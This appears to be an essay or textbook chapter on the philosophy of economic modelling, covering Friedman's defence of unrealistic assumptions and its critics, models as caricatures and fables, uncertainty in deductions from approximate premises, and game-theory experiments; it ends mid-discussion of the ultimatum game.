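The German philosopher Hans Vaihinger built a general theory of knowledge around the use of false assumptions in *The Philosophy of "As If"* (1911). As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hans Vaihinger* explains, he distinguished hypotheses from fictions. People propose a hypothesis as a description of reality, so evidence can count against it, whereas they use a fiction without believing it and may keep it for as long as it helps them. One of Vaihinger's examples was Adam Smith's assumption that people act only from self-interest. He also insisted that an idea's usefulness does not show that it is true.

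An economist who answers critics by saying that perfectly informed workers are only a fiction cannot then advise a government that its workers are well informed.

Vaihinger also distinguished fictions that are merely false from those that contradict themselves. Physicists use a merely false one when they treat the sun and the earth as points with no size. This simplifies the calculation and barely changes the result for the earth's path. Mathematicians used a contradictory one when they found the area of a circle by treating it as a polygon. The idea is contradictory because a polygon has straight sides and a circle has none.

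Contradictory fictions are more dangerous, because in standard modern logic every statement follows from a contradiction. According to the encyclopedia, the philosopher Anthony Appiah suggests that people who use models well have learned which inferences to draw from them and which to avoid. That may be true of a good mathematician, but other people can't check this skill as they can check a proof. In the case of the circle, mathematicians eventually avoided the contradiction by proving that the areas of polygons with more and more sides come as close to the circle's area as anyone likes.

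Economic man is usually a fiction that is false but consistent. Assuming that he has perfect foresight can make the fiction contradict itself. Oskar Morgenstern illustrated this in 1935 with Sherlock Holmes, who is escaping from Professor Moriarty by train. Holmes wants to get off at a different station from Moriarty, who wants to get off at the same one as Holmes. If each correctly foresaw the other's choice and acted on it, they would have to get off both at the same station and at different stations.

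### Friedman's essay of 1953

In 1953 the American economist Milton Friedman published *The Methodology of Positive Economics*, the best-known defence of false assumptions. According to the standard theory, a firm expands until the last unit it makes costs as much as it brings in. When researchers asked businesspeople how they made decisions, many described simpler methods, such as adding a margin to average cost. Friedman compared testing the theory this way to testing theories of longevity by asking octogenarians why they had lived so long.

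He held that economics aims to predict what nobody has yet observed. Economists should therefore judge a hypothesis only by its predictions about the kind of phenomena they designed it to explain. He began with the formula for a body falling in a vacuum,

*s = ½gt²*,

where *s* is the distance fallen, *t* the time and *g* the acceleration due to gravity. It works well for a compact ball dropped from a roof, although the air pressure there is about 15 pounds per square inch instead of zero. At the same pressure it fails badly for a feather. It also fails for a ball dropped from an aeroplane at 30,000 feet, where the pressure is much lower, because the ball stops accelerating long before it lands. So nobody can tell from the air pressure alone whether the vacuum is a good enough assumption. Friedman concluded that an assumption is good enough if it yields predictions accurate enough for the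 purpose.

Friedman proposed that the leaves on a tree grow as if each one sought as much sunlight as possible, knew the physics of light and could move at once to any free position. This hypothesis correctly predicts that leaves are usually denser on the south side, and that the difference shrinks or disappears if something shades that side. Leaves do not seek anything, but the hypothesis concerns only how densely they grow. Similarly, someone could predict an expert billiard player's shots by supposing that he solves the equations for the paths of the balls, even if the player says that he "just figures it out". Friedman argued that firms likewise behave as if they knew all their costs and revenues and calculated how to earn the highest expected return.

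Friedman wrote that "the more significant the theory, the more unrealistic the assumptions", because an important theory explains a lot from a few factors and ignores everything else. He added that unrealistic assumptions do not make a theory significant. A completely realistic theory of the wheat market would have to include the colour of each trader's eyes. Critics would reply that economists may leave out eye colour but not costs. Friedman asked how they could know this except by finding that costs improve the predictions and eye colour does not.

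Friedman was right that listing how an assumption differs from reality does not show whether the differences matter. But one of his own examples suggests that economists need to know more than how well past predictions turned out. He thought an economist could correctly predict the effect of a cigarette tax by treating the manufacturers as perfect competitors, meaning firms that sell an identical product and are each too small to affect its price. The same assumption would have failed under price controls in the Second World War. Costs rose while the legal maximum price stayed the same, so perfect competitors would have cut production. The manufacturers instead produced more, presumably because each wanted to protect its brand and market share.

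Friedman wrote that economists would doubtless have foreseen this failure. The obvious way to foresee it is to compare the assumption with the facts and notice that real cigarette firms have brands to protect. He could answer that the rules for when to use a model are part of the hypothesis, and economists improve them with experience. But he admitted that those rules are never complete and that applying them takes judgement.

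Hoyningen-Huene points out that Friedman's examples contain two different sorts of falsehood. The formula for falling bodies leaves out air resistance, which physicists can add back step by step. The story about leaves replaces the real cause, growth in sunlight, with calculation by the leaf, and no series of small corrections would turn one into the other. The assumption that firms solve equations is of this second sort, so the success of the vacuum formula does little to support the theory of the firm. Physicists do sometimes replace a cause in this way. They have treated the nucleus of an atom as a drop of liquid, although it consists of separate particles, because the predictions were good enough and they had no better model at the time.

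### Whether competition weeds out bad decisions

Friedman used natural selection to explain why the false assumption that firms' owners calculate how to maximise returns can still predict how firms behave. An owner may set prices by habit or even by chance. Firms whose prices happen to bring in close to the highest possible return can expand, while the others lose resources and survive only with money from outside. After a time, most of the remaining firms will behave as if their owners had calculated correctly.

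The American economist Armen Alchian had published a similar but more modest argument in 1950. He argued that a firm must make a profit to survive, but it need not make the largest profit possible. Suppose a town has two bakeries, one earning 40 euros a week and the other 60, although a baker who made no mistakes could earn 100. Competition may close the less profitable bakery, but it won't push the other towards 100 until someone with better habits opens a shop.

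Sidney Winter argued in 1964 that selection works only if firms keep their habits long enough for it to act on them, and if the more profitable firms grow. A baker who always adds the same margin may do well for years and badly once flour prices start to jump. This is a serious weakness in the argument from selection, because economists most often want to know what firms will do after something has changed. Tjalling Koopmans, a Dutch-American economist, had suggested in 1957 that if selection is why economists believe that firms maximise profits, they should assume selection and work out what follows from it.

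The argument is weaker still for households. Someone who takes out an expensive mortgage will be poorer, but competition does not remove her from the mortgage market. Friedman's billiard player is also an unusually favourable case, because he became an expert by playing thousands of shots and seeing each result immediately. Most people choose a pension only a few times and find out decades later whether they chose well.

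### Samuelson, Nagel and Simon reply

Paul Samuelson, who had proposed revealed preference, called Friedman's doctrine the "F-twist". In 1963 he argued that a false assumption is always a false prediction as well, because every statement implies itself and a theory's consequences therefore include its assumptions. For example, a theory that assumes managers know the cost of each extra unit also implies that anyone who visits the firm will find managers who know this.

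Friedman could answer that economists did not design the theory to predict what visitors find. Samuelson argued that in that case they should keep only the part of the theory that gives correct results. Fritz Machlup objected in 1964 that this would leave economists without theories, because any theory goes beyond the evidence for it. Machlup was right that a broad theory can suggest predictions nobody would otherwise think of. But a correct prediction about cigarette prices is little evidence that managers know their costs.

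The philosopher Ernest Nagel, also in 1963, pointed out that people call an assumption "unrealistic" for different reasons:

- it leaves something out;
- it is false, or very unlikely on the evidence;
- it describes an ideal case, such as a frictionless surface, that nothing fits exactly.

Friedman's examples of the wheat traders and the vacuum do not answer the critics of the theory of the firm. Those critics objected that the theory's assumptions are false, because managers do not know or calculate what it assumes they do. The wheat trader example shows only that every theory leaves something out, and the vacuum example shows only that scientists can learn from ideal cases.

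The American economist and psychologist Herbert Simon, in *Testability and Approximation*, questioned whether the theory's predictions had succeeded at all. Hausman (2007) reprints this short essay of 1963 in *The Philosophy of Economics*. Simon divided the theory into three statements:

- X: businesspeople want to maximise profits;
- Y: they can and do make the calculations that show them how;
- Z: market prices and quantities are at the levels that maximise the profits of the firms.

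Friedman argued that economists could assume that businesspeople want to maximise profits (X) and can work out how to do so (Y), even if both assumptions were false, as long as actual prices and quantities were the ones that maximise profits (Z). Simon replied that nobody had ever observed Z. To check it, an economist would have to work out which prices and quantities maximise each firm's profit, and she is no better able to do this than the firm. The argument that competition selects profit-maximising firms does not help, because nobody can identify those firms to check whether they are the ones that survive. Any reason for believing Z must therefore come from evidence about how businesspeople behave, and Simon thought most of this evidence showed Y to be false. He wanted economists to find true replacements for X and Y by observation and build a new theory of markets on them.

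Even if economists cannot test whether prices are at the best level, they can test how prices change, but success with such predictions does not show which account of the firm is right. The theory predicts that a cigarette tax will raise the price, and it does. But a firm that adds a fixed margin to its costs would raise its price too. Friedman himself noted that a price rise exactly equal to the tax fits both competition and certain cases of monopoly.

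### Looking under the bonnet

Hausman (the editor of the anthology) grants Friedman's aim and rejects his conclusion. He sets out the argument implicit in the essay in three steps:

1. A good hypothesis makes correct predictions about the phenomena it is meant to explain.
2. The only test of a hypothesis is therefore whether it makes those predictions correctly.
3. So nothing else, including the truth of its assumptions, matters in judging it.

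Even if a good theory is one that predicts well, it does not follow that economists should test it only by its predictions. A good used car is one that drives safely, cheaply and comfortably, but a buyer still has reason to look at the engine, because a test drive covers only a small part of the car's future and a worn part may fail a month later. She could sensibly ignore the engine only if she could drive the car through its whole future before paying. Economists also have only a sample of a theory's predictions, and they need the theory most in conditions where nobody has yet tried it.

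Hausman accepts that some faults do not matter, just as a broken air conditioner does not matter in Alaska, and that a long record of good performance makes inspection less important. But that record was set under particular conditions. Gibbard and Varian (1978), in *Economic Models*, make a similar point about policy. Economists often use a model to predict what will happen after a change in the economic environment, and they have no reason to trust such predictions unless the model's conclusions are accurate because its assumptions are accurate.

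Friedman did examine assumptions in his own work. Picchio's *When the "Realism of Assumptions" Mattered* describes Friedman's 1968 address to the American Economic Association. Many economists then relied on the Phillips curve, a pattern in which unemployment was lower when inflation was higher. It had predicted well for years, so by the standard of his 1953 essay Friedman had little reason to question it. But he asked what workers believed. Workers who expect stable prices overestimate what their wages can buy when inflation rises, so they accept more work. Once they notice the higher prices, they ask for higher wages, and unemployment returns to its former level. Friedman concluded that governments could not lower unemployment permanently by accepting more inflation, and in the 1970s inflation and unemployment were both high.

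Historians dispute parts of this story, including how far economists had believed in a permanent trade-off. The reasoning still shows how facts about people can reveal a weakness hidden by good predictions. Hoover (2004), in *Milton Friedman's Stance*, reads Friedman as a causal realist, someone who wants to find the true causes of what he observes. That reading fits the 1968 address better than it fits the best-known pages of the essay.

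### Musgrave's three kinds of assumption

In 1981 the philosopher Alan Musgrave argued that Friedman had confused assumptions that do different jobs. Take an economist who predicts how many workers will move to the factory in the next town, and who assumes that moving costs nothing. Suppose the workers' gains in pay range evenly from 0 to 50 euros a week. Her model predicts that practically all of them will move. She might mean any of the following:

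- **Negligibility assumption:** moving has a cost, but it makes no noticeable difference to the result. If the cost comes to 2 euros a week, only 4% of workers would lose by moving, and she is roughly right. If it comes to 25 euros, half would lose, and she is wrong.
- **Domain assumption:** the prediction applies only to people who can move for nothing, such as those with a free room at a relative's house near the factory. A cost of 25 euros for everyone else does not refute it, but it then covers very few workers.
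- **Heuristic assumption:** she ignores the cost for now to keep the first calculation simple, and will add it later. Until she does, she has made no prediction about the real town.

The evidence an assumption needs depends on what the economist means by it, even when the wording is the same. Musgrave used this distinction to reject Friedman's remark that significant theories have unrealistic assumptions. A physicist who neglects the air around a falling ball is claiming that the air makes no noticeable difference, which is true. A domain assumption limits a theory to the cases where the assumption holds, so if it almost never holds, the theory applies to almost nothing and is less significant.

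Musgrave also noticed that an assumption can change from one kind to another. The economist may first say that moving costs are negligible. If half the workers then stay, she may say she meant only people who can move for free. If hardly anyone can, she may call the assumption a first step. Each change protects her model from the evidence by weakening her claim, so anyone using her prediction should ask, before the results come in, which of the three kinds of assumption she is making.

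### What an imaginary market can show about a real one

Economists often build models that they do not expect to make accurate predictions. George Akerlof's 1970 model of the used-car market is a famous example. In a simple version, the values of cars to their owners are spread evenly between 0 and 2,000 euros. Buyers value every car at one and a half times what it is worth to its owner, so every sale could benefit both sides. But only the owner knows how good the car is.

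Suppose the price is 1,000 euros. Owners offer only cars they value at 1,000 euros or less. These cars are worth 500 on average to their owners and 750 to buyers, so nobody will pay 1,000. If the price falls to 750, owners withdraw the better cars, and the remaining ones are worth only about 563 on average to buyers. At any price above zero, the average car on offer is worth less to buyers than the price, so nobody sells a car.

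No real market for used cars is like this. Dealers have reputations, buyers bring mechanics and sellers offer guarantees. The Finnish philosopher Uskali Mäki compares such models to laboratory experiments. Akerlof assumed away mechanics and guarantees to isolate the effect of hidden quality, much as an experimenter pumps the air out of a tube to isolate the effect of gravity. On this view, false assumptions can help economists to state a truth about one cause. Someone using his model may conclude that hidden quality tends to drive good cars off the market. Much as Mill required, she still needs evidence that this cause is at work in the market she is studying, and that nothing else outweighs it.

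The philosopher Nancy Cartwright objects that economic models add assumptions as well as removing other causes. Economists have few general principles to reason from, so they have to describe the imaginary economy in detail before they can deduce anything. The result may then depend on those details as well as on the cause they wanted to isolate. Suppose the worst car in the car market is worth 1,000 euros to its owner instead of 0. At a price of 2,000, every owner is willing to sell. The average car is worth 1,500 to its owner and 2,250 to a buyer, so every car can be sold. The market no longer collapses, even though quality is just as hidden as before. The model still supports the idea that a low price discourages the owners of good cars, but not the conclusion that hidden quality by itself destroys a market.

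Gibbard and Varian compare some models to caricatures, which exaggerate a feature, even to the point of distortion, to give an impression of it. They contrast these with approximations, whose assumptions economists take to be close to the truth. Gibbard and Varian see the difference as one of degree. A cartoonist can make a politician recognisable by doubling the size of his nose, but the drawing is not a reliable guide to his measurements. Similarly, Akerlof's model can help a user recognise the problem of hidden quality in a real market, but it does not provide an estimate of how many sales the problem prevents.

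The English economist Robert Sugden suggested in 2000 that models describe "credible worlds". He compared a model to a realistic novel, whose characters never lived but behave as people might. Someone who has seen the same pattern in several real cities may expect it in another, and Sugden thought people can reason from imaginary cities to real ones in a similar way. A user of a used-car model may therefore conclude that hidden quality could explain why good used cars are scarce in her town. Her confidence should depend on how closely the model resembles the town, so the realism of the assumptions still matters. Credibility is also an uncertain guide, since a story can convince people merely because it is familiar.

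In 2014 the economists Itzhak Gilboa, Andrew Postlewaite, Larry Samuelson and David Schmeidler argued that a model can serve as an analogy. People facing a new problem often look for similar past cases instead of applying a general rule, and a model gives them a theoretical case to consider alongside those from history and experiments. An official thinking about health insurance might notice that customers know more about their health than the insurer does, just as owners in a model of the used-car market know more about their cars than buyers do. She may then expect healthy customers to leave when premiums rise. She still has to judge whether the resemblance is close enough by looking at real insurance markets, including any in which healthy people stayed.

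The Israeli economist Ariel Rubinstein makes the most modest claim. He has written that "model" sounds more scientific than "fable", but that he sees little difference between them. A good fable leaves out most of life and still teaches a lesson that people remember when they make decisions. It does not predict what will happen, and another fable may teach the opposite lesson. On this account, a minister deciding whether to make car dealers disclose faults can learn from Akerlof to ask who knows what about the cars. She needs evidence from real dealers and buyers to find out whether disclosure would help and be worth the cost.

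## What a valid deduction shows when its premises are only roughly true

Using a model as more than a fable means applying its conclusions to people who fit its assumptions only roughly. Validity alone does not justify this, because it guarantees a true conclusion only when the premises are exactly true.

### Duhem's requirement

The French physicist and philosopher Pierre Duhem described this problem for physics in *The Aim and Structure of Physical Theory* (1906). Physicists calculate with exact numbers, but their instruments give only approximate ones. If a gauge reads 10 atmospheres and may be off by 0.05, any pressure from 9.95 to 10.05 fits the reading. A physicist who uses that reading to calculate the melting point of ice gets a range of answers. The calculation is useful if her thermometer cannot tell those answers apart, but not if they differ by a degree.

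Duhem concluded that a physicist cannot yet use a proof that one exact statement follows from another. She must also prove that the conclusion stays nearly true when the premise is only nearly true, and work out how large an error in the conclusion results from a given error in the premise.

Better instruments usually help, but Duhem thought some deductions would always be useless. In an example he took from the mathematician Jacques Hadamard, a ball slides without friction over a surface shaped like a bull's forehead, with horns and ears that extend forever. From one exact starting point and direction, the ball circles the right horn forever. But however precisely a physicist measures the start, her measurement also fits paths that circle the horn for a while and then run off along any of the horns or ears. A better measurement only increases the number of turns before the paths separate.

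Park (2026), in *Blindspots of empiricism in the discovery of chaos theory*, argues that Duhem and Hadamard drew the wrong lesson from this. By dismissing such questions as meaningless for physics, they helped delay chaos theory, the study of systems in which tiny initial differences grow large. Physicists now calculate how quickly nearby paths separate, and from that how soon their predictions will fail. A forecaster still has to meet Duhem's requirement, but learning that a deduction fails it can reveal something new about the system.

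Economists have often assumed that small errors in their premises lead to only small errors in their conclusions. Mill wrote that "in proportion as the actual facts recede from the hypothesis", an economist must allow a corresponding deviation from his conclusion. Simon, who called Friedman's doctrine a "principle of unreality", relied on a similar principle of continuity, which says that conclusions are nearly right if real conditions are close enough to the assumptions. This holds for some models but not others, so economists have to check it for each model.

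Akerlof's used-car model passes the check. Suppose again that the owners' values are spread evenly up to 2,000 euros and that buyers value each car at one and a half times as much, but let the worst car be worth *a* to its owner instead of nothing. At a price *p*, the cars on offer are then worth (*a* + *p*)/2 on average to their owners and 0.75(*a* + *p*) to buyers. Buyers will pay *p* only if

*0.75(a + p) ≥ p*, which means that *p ≤ 3a*.

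If the worst car is worthless, *a* is 0 and nobody sells a car. If the worst car is worth 10 euros, the price can reach 30, and about 1% of the cars can change hands. A small error in the assumption produces a small error in the conclusion. The economist can also calculate the effect of larger errors. Sales stay below 5% as long as the worst car is worth less than about 48 euros, but every car can be sold once the worst is worth 667.

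Other arguments fail the check even though they are very short. If everyone laid off at the mill lives in the town, and everyone in the town has a job, it validly follows that everyone laid off at the mill has a job. Suppose instead that 48 of the 50 people laid off live in the town, and that 1,940 of the town's 2,000 adults have jobs. Both premises are nearly true, but those 48 people may all be among the 60 adults without work, in which case at most two of the 50 have jobs. An economist takes the same risk when she infers what the workers affected by a policy will do from what most workers do.

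### How uncertainty adds up

Reasoning from premises that may be false is easier than reasoning from premises that are inexact, because a general theorem covers the first case. The uncertainty of a statement is the probability that it is false, and in a valid argument the uncertainty of the conclusion is at most the sum of the uncertainties of the premises. The theorem is named after the American philosopher Ernest Adams, although the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Probability* (2013) credits Patrick Suppes with establishing it first, in 1966.

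The conclusion of a valid argument can be false only if at least one premise is false. The probability that at least one premise is false is never greater than the sum of each premise's probability of being false, so the probability that the conclusion is false can't exceed that sum either.

If ten premises are each 95% certain, their uncertainties of 5% add up to 50%, so a valid argument from them guarantees only that its conclusion is at least 50% probable. With twenty such premises, the uncertainties add up to 100%, and the argument doesn't guarantee the conclusion any probability above zero.

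These figures are minimums. A conclusion may be true for some other reason even if a premise is false. If it is true only when every premise is, its probability depends on whether the errors occur together:

| Premises, each 95% certain | Lowest possible probability of the conclusion | If the errors are independent | If the premises are all true or all false together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90% | 90% | 95% |
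| 5 | 75% | 77% | 95% |
| 10 | 50% | 60% | 95% |
| 20 | 0% | 36% | 95% |

The lowest figures apply when no two premises are ever false together. Adams and Levine explain in *On the Uncertainties Transmitted from Premises to Conclusions in Deductive Inferences* that this worst case is always logically possible when an argument needs all of its premises.

An argument is safer if its conclusion would still follow without some of its premises. Suppose a planner concludes that a new factory will open and that workers will be able to reach it. She is 95% certain that it will open, and 90% certain of each of two ways to get there, a new road and a new railway. She also assumes, with 80% certainty, that the town hall will get a new roof. The four uncertainties add up to 45%. But the roof is irrelevant to the conclusion, and workers will be unable to reach the factory only if neither the road nor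 the railway is built, which has a probability of at most 10%. With the 5% chance that the factory does not open, the uncertainty of her conclusion is at most 15%.

Adams and Levine turned this into a general method by giving each premise a weight. The weight is 1 if the argument needs the premise, 0 if the premise is irrelevant, and often a fraction if other premises can partly replace it. They suggest that people concerned mainly with the conclusion should take the most care over the premises with the greatest weight.

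Adams and Levine also describe a telephone survey of 1,000 people, of whom 629 say they are Democrats. If each answer has a 1% chance of being wrong, the theorem guarantees nothing about the conclusion that exactly 629 are Democrats. The conclusion that at least 600 are Democrats is much safer, because it holds even if 29 of those 629 answers are wrong. Its uncertainty is at most 21% however the errors are related, and less than one in a billion if they are independent. Adams and Levine call some valid inferences "deceptively deductive" because they seem convincing only to someone who has silently assumed that errors are independent. That assumption needs evidence, since a badly worded question, for example, could mislead many people in the same way.

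The theorem does not help with the false assumptions that economists use most. "Every worker takes the best-paid job" is certainly false, so its uncertainty is 100%, and the theorem guarantees nothing about a conclusion that needs it. For premises that are probably true, logic does provide the continuity that Duhem asked for. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that we can make the conclusion of a valid argument as close to certain as we like by making the premises certain enough. The example of the laid-off mill workers shows that no such rule holds for premises that are false but close to the truth. An economist can switch to a weaker premise that is probably true, such as "at least 80% of these workers will take the best-paid job", but then she has to work out again what follows from it.

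### The lottery paradox

The American philosopher Henry Kyburg showed how someone can accept many reasonable premises and still reach an absurd conclusion. In a lottery with 1,000 tickets and one winner, each ticket has a 99.9% chance of losing. Someone who accepts any statement at least that probable will accept, for each ticket, that it will lose. Together these 1,000 statements imply that no ticket will win, but she knows that one will. The premises' uncertainties add up to exactly 100%, and the conclusion is as uncertain as Adams's theorem allows, because two tickets cannot both win.

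Some philosophers conclude that nobody should fully accept a statement that is less than certain. Kyburg instead rejected the rule that a person who accepts each of two statements must also accept them together. On either view, an economist cannot justify a model by defending its assumptions one at a time, because a reader may find each of thirty assumptions reasonable and still be right to doubt what follows from all of them.

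### When a small doubt reverses the conclusion

Two farmers share an irrigation ditch, and each decides every week whether to help clear it. If both help, each gains 3. If neither helps, each gains 1. If only one helps, the helper gains nothing and the other gains 5. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by refusing to cooperate, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both refuse.

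Suppose the farmers are selfish and both know that they will share the ditch for exactly ten weeks. In the tenth week, helping cannot bring any help in return, so neither helps. In the ninth week, both know that nobody will help in the tenth whatever they do now, so neither helps then either. The same reasoning, called backward induction, applies to every earlier week, so the farmers never help each other and each ends up with 10 instead of 30. This outcome occurs in every equilibrium of the game, meaning any state in which neither farmer would gain by changing only their own choices.

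Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982), in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, changed one premise. They considered a player who thinks there is a small chance that the other player is a reciprocator, someone who cooperates at first and then copies their opponent's previous move.

Suppose every selfish farmer refuses to help from the start. A farmer who helps in the first week to see what her neighbour is like loses 1 if he is selfish. If he is a reciprocator, she can keep helping through the ninth week and refuse in the tenth, for a total of 32, which is 18 more than she would get by never helping. Helping in the first week is therefore worthwhile if the chance that he is a reciprocator is greater than 1 in 19, or about 5%. Over a hundred weeks she would gain 198, so a chance greater than 1 in 199 is enough.

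A selfish neighbour who expects her to try this has a reason to act like a reciprocator, because he will then receive help for many weeks. Kreps and colleagues proved that the number of rounds in which either player refuses to cooperate has an upper limit that does not depend on the game's length. If the limit were 20 rounds, the players would cooperate in at least 980 rounds of a 1,000-round game.

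In a game of fixed length, a small enough doubt that the other player is selfish hardly changes the prediction, so Simon's principle holds. But the longer the game, the smaller the doubt has to be. An economist who knows only that each player is 99% certain the other is selfish can't tell whether to predict no cooperation or cooperation nearly all the time.

The players may also be unsure when the game will end. They have common knowledge of the number of rounds if both know it, both know that the other knows it, and so on without end. According to *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, a very small departure from common knowledge makes cooperation possible. The corrected model is more realistic but predicts much less, because the same departure also allows almost any other outcome that gives each player at least what they could secure alone.

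Kreps and colleagues assumed that players have this doubt. Guttman's *Rational actors, tit-for-tat types, and the evolution of cooperation* offers an explanation for it, using an evolutionary model that includes rational players. Nachbar's *The evolution of cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma* (1989) simulated the evolution of behaviour in the game and found that cooperation eventually died out, as backward induction implies. But partial cooperation could flourish for long periods first, which an economist who knew only the equilibrium would not expect.

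Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey tested backward induction on real people in 1992 with the centipede game. The game starts with two piles of money, 40 cents and 10 cents, and two players who alternate turns. On each turn, a player can either end the game by taking the larger pile and leaving the smaller one to the other player, or pass, which doubles both piles. The short version has four turns, and if both players always pass, the first gets 6.40 dollars and the second 1.60.

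On the last turn, the second player gets $3.20 by taking and $1.60 by passing, so she should take. The first player would then be left with 80 cents, so he should take $1.60 one turn earlier. By the same reasoning, he should take the 40 cents at the very start.

Only 37 of the 662 games ended on the first turn. In 23 games both players passed every time, and the rest ended in between. McKelvey and Palfrey explained much of this by supposing that about 5% of players are altruists who always pass, and that the other players know this and sometimes make mistakes. A selfish player may then pass early for the same reason that a selfish farmer helps with the ditch.

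Players might also fail to think several turns ahead. Ignacio Palacios-Huerta and Oscar Volij reported in 2009 that chess players usually stopped on the first turn when they played each other. But in 2011 Steven Levitt, John List and Sally Sadoff found that their chess players almost never did, although many of them solved a different game that requires backward induction. So failing to think ahead is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

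### Poverty lines, conflicting laws and closed libraries

Classical logic, the standard logic of mathematics, also makes simplifications that cause trouble on public questions, such as treating every statement as either true or false. A household that lives on 5,000 euros a year is poor, and one extra euro does not stop a poor household from being poor. Applying this second premise 95,000 times leads to the conclusion that a household with 100,000 euros is poor. Adams's theorem explains part of the error. Even if each step were 99.99% certain, the uncertainties would add up to far more than 100%, so the argument would guarantee nothing about its conclusion.

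Statisticians deal with this by setting an income threshold. The European Union counts people as at risk of poverty if their household income, after taxes and benefits and adjusted for household size, is below 60% of the national median. Statisticians can then calculate exactly, but their results describe only people below that threshold. A government could lower the official number by giving a few euros to households just under the threshold, without making anyone noticeably less poor.

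Duhem could call 9.95 atmospheres close to 10 because pressure has a scale. Categories such as being unemployed or belonging to a household often have no such scale. The online book Meaningness makes a related objection, that approximation explains why numerical models succeed in some fields but not how rational models work in general.

Contradictory premises cause a different problem, because in classical logic every statement follows from them. Suppose one witness says that a shop was open and another says that it was not, and a judge accepts both statements as premises. From "the shop was open" she can infer "the shop was open or the mayor is a spy". Since she also accepts that the shop was not open, she can then infer that the mayor is a spy. A real judge would instead doubt one of the witnesses.

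Laws can conflict too, as when one requires a firm to keep its records for ten years and another requires it to destroy them after five. Lawyers often resolve this by preferring the later law or the more specific one. A committee that votes on statements one by one can adopt a contradictory set, even if each member's views are consistent. Adams and Levine think people more often hold conflicting beliefs at different times, because they accept a statement and then retract it when they find evidence against it.

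Classical logic does not allow this sort of retraction, because a conclusion that follows from some premises still follows when someone adds another. In 1989 the psychologist Ruth Byrne tested whether people reason this way. She told participants that if a student has an essay to write, she will study late in the library, and that the student has an essay to write. Of those who saw only these premises, 96% concluded that the student would study late. Of those who also read that she will study late in the library if it stays open, only 38% drew that conclusion, although it still follows.

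Byrne argued that people do not reason by applying formal rules to the word "if". Her critics replied that the extra premise reminds people that the library may be closed, which makes them doubt the premise about the essay. On this view they are reasoning well, because doubt about a premise should make them less sure of the conclusion. Either way, ordinary reasoning is often defeasible, meaning that people withdraw a sensible conclusion when they learn something new.

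Adams had already questioned the usual formal treatment of "if" in *The Logic of Conditionals* (1965). In one of his examples, Smith will retire if Brown wins the election, and Brown will win if Smith dies before it. The usual rules then imply that if Smith dies before the election, he will retire. Each premise sounds reasonable alone, but in accepting the first we assume that Smith is alive.

Economic forecasts can go wrong in the same way. If wages rise, people spend more, and if a war causes a shortage of workers, wages rise. But people may not spend more if there is a war, because the first statement may hold only in peacetime.

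### Toulmin and Harman on what to do with an argument

The British philosopher Stephen Toulmin argued in *The Uses of Argument* (1958) that logicians had modelled all reasoning on mathematics when they should have looked at law. He divided an argument into parts that do different jobs. The claim that workers will move to the factory in the next town could look like this:

- data: the factory pays 50 euros a week more than the mill;
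- warrant: workers generally take a better-paid job within reach;
- backing: evidence of how many workers moved when other factories opened;
- qualifier: the claim is that most of them will probably move;
- rebuttal: they will not if moving costs more than they would gain, or if they expect the factory to close.

A logician could rewrite this as a valid argument by adding premises. Toulmin's version has the advantage of showing the evidence for the general rule and the conditions under which the economist should withdraw her claim. It does not show how probable the claim is, so she would still need something like Adams's theorem for that.

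The American philosopher Gilbert Harman distinguished logic from reasoning in *Change in View* (1986). Logic concerns which statements follow from which, while reasoning involves changing one's beliefs. Someone who discovers that her beliefs imply a surprising conclusion can accept the conclusion or give up one of those beliefs, and logic does not determine which she should do.

When Savage found that his choices in the Allais paradox violated the independence axiom, he changed one of them to fit it, whereas Allais rejected the axiom. Similarly, if two farmers who share a ditch for ten weeks help each other, at least one premise of the backward induction that predicts they won't must be false, but the proof does not show which. The farmers may care about each other, or doubt that the other is selfish, or not have thought about the tenth week. An economist's proof therefore gives people a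 reason to believe its conclusion only if they are more confident that all the premises are true than that the conclusion is false.

### Repairs, and what formalisation achieves

A defender of classical logic can deal with Byrne's example by adding the missing condition to the premise. The student will study late if she has an essay to write and the library stays open, so nobody can draw the conclusion without knowing whether the library is open. This is often the best repair, because people then know what to check. But the list of conditions could go on indefinitely, since the student must also be well and still have her books. An economist can close such a list by adding "and nothing else interferes", but can then excuse any failed prediction by saying that something interfered, which Mill tried to prevent.

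Probabilities can allow for exceptions without listing them all. The student may be 95% likely to study late if she has an essay, and only 1% likely if she has an essay and the library is closed. These figures are consistent with each other. But someone has to estimate them, and for a new policy there may be little evidence to go on.

Other logicians change the rules so that statements can be true to a degree, or so that a reasoner can withdraw conclusions. Some change them so that a contradiction no longer implies every statement, but this usually means giving up the step from "A or B" and "not A" to "B", which people use constantly.

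The philosophers Stewart Shapiro and Roy Cook treat logic as an idealised model. On their view, a sharp border between poor and not poor is a convenience of the model and need not match anything in how people use the word. This is the most convincing reply about vagueness, because it lets us keep the simple rules while acknowledging that they simplify. But Duhem's requirement then applies to the logic too, so an economist has to show that her conclusion does not depend on where she drew the border. If she finds that poverty has fallen, she can repeat the calculation with the line at 50% and 70% of the median income.

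The proof about the repeated prisoner's dilemma shows how useful it can be to state assumptions formally, as Mill wanted. People can argue for years about whether selfish people can cooperate without anyone to enforce their promises. Writing the argument out as a proof shows that it depends on a known last round and on each player being certain that the other is selfish. Kreps and colleagues could then change the assumption about certainty and calculate the effect. Formalisation also helps critics, because anyone who accepts the steps but rejects the conclusion can look for the mistake in a definite list of premises.

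## How well rational-choice models predict individuals

Researchers can test some of economists' premises on one person at a time. The two they have tested most often are that people care only about their own money and that people value gambles by expected utility. Both often fail. A theory with a false premise may still predict well, so researchers have also measured how much of people's predictable behaviour each theory captures.

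### Offers that people refuse

In the ultimatum game, an experimenter gives one player, the proposer, a sum of money such as 10 euros. The proposer offers part of it to a stranger, the responder. If she accepts, they divide the money as he suggested. If she refuses, neither gets anything. They play once and never learn each other's identity. A responder who cares only about money will accept a single cent, and a proposer who knows this will offer no more.

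The German economists Werner Güth, Rolf Schmittberger and Bernd Schwarze published the first experiment on the ultimatum game in 1982, with 21 pairs and sums of 4 or 10 marks. Falk reports in *Experimental and behavioral economics* that the average offer was 37% and that seven proposers offered half. When the players returned a week later, the average offer fell to 32% and only two proposers offered half, but responders refused five of the 21 offers.

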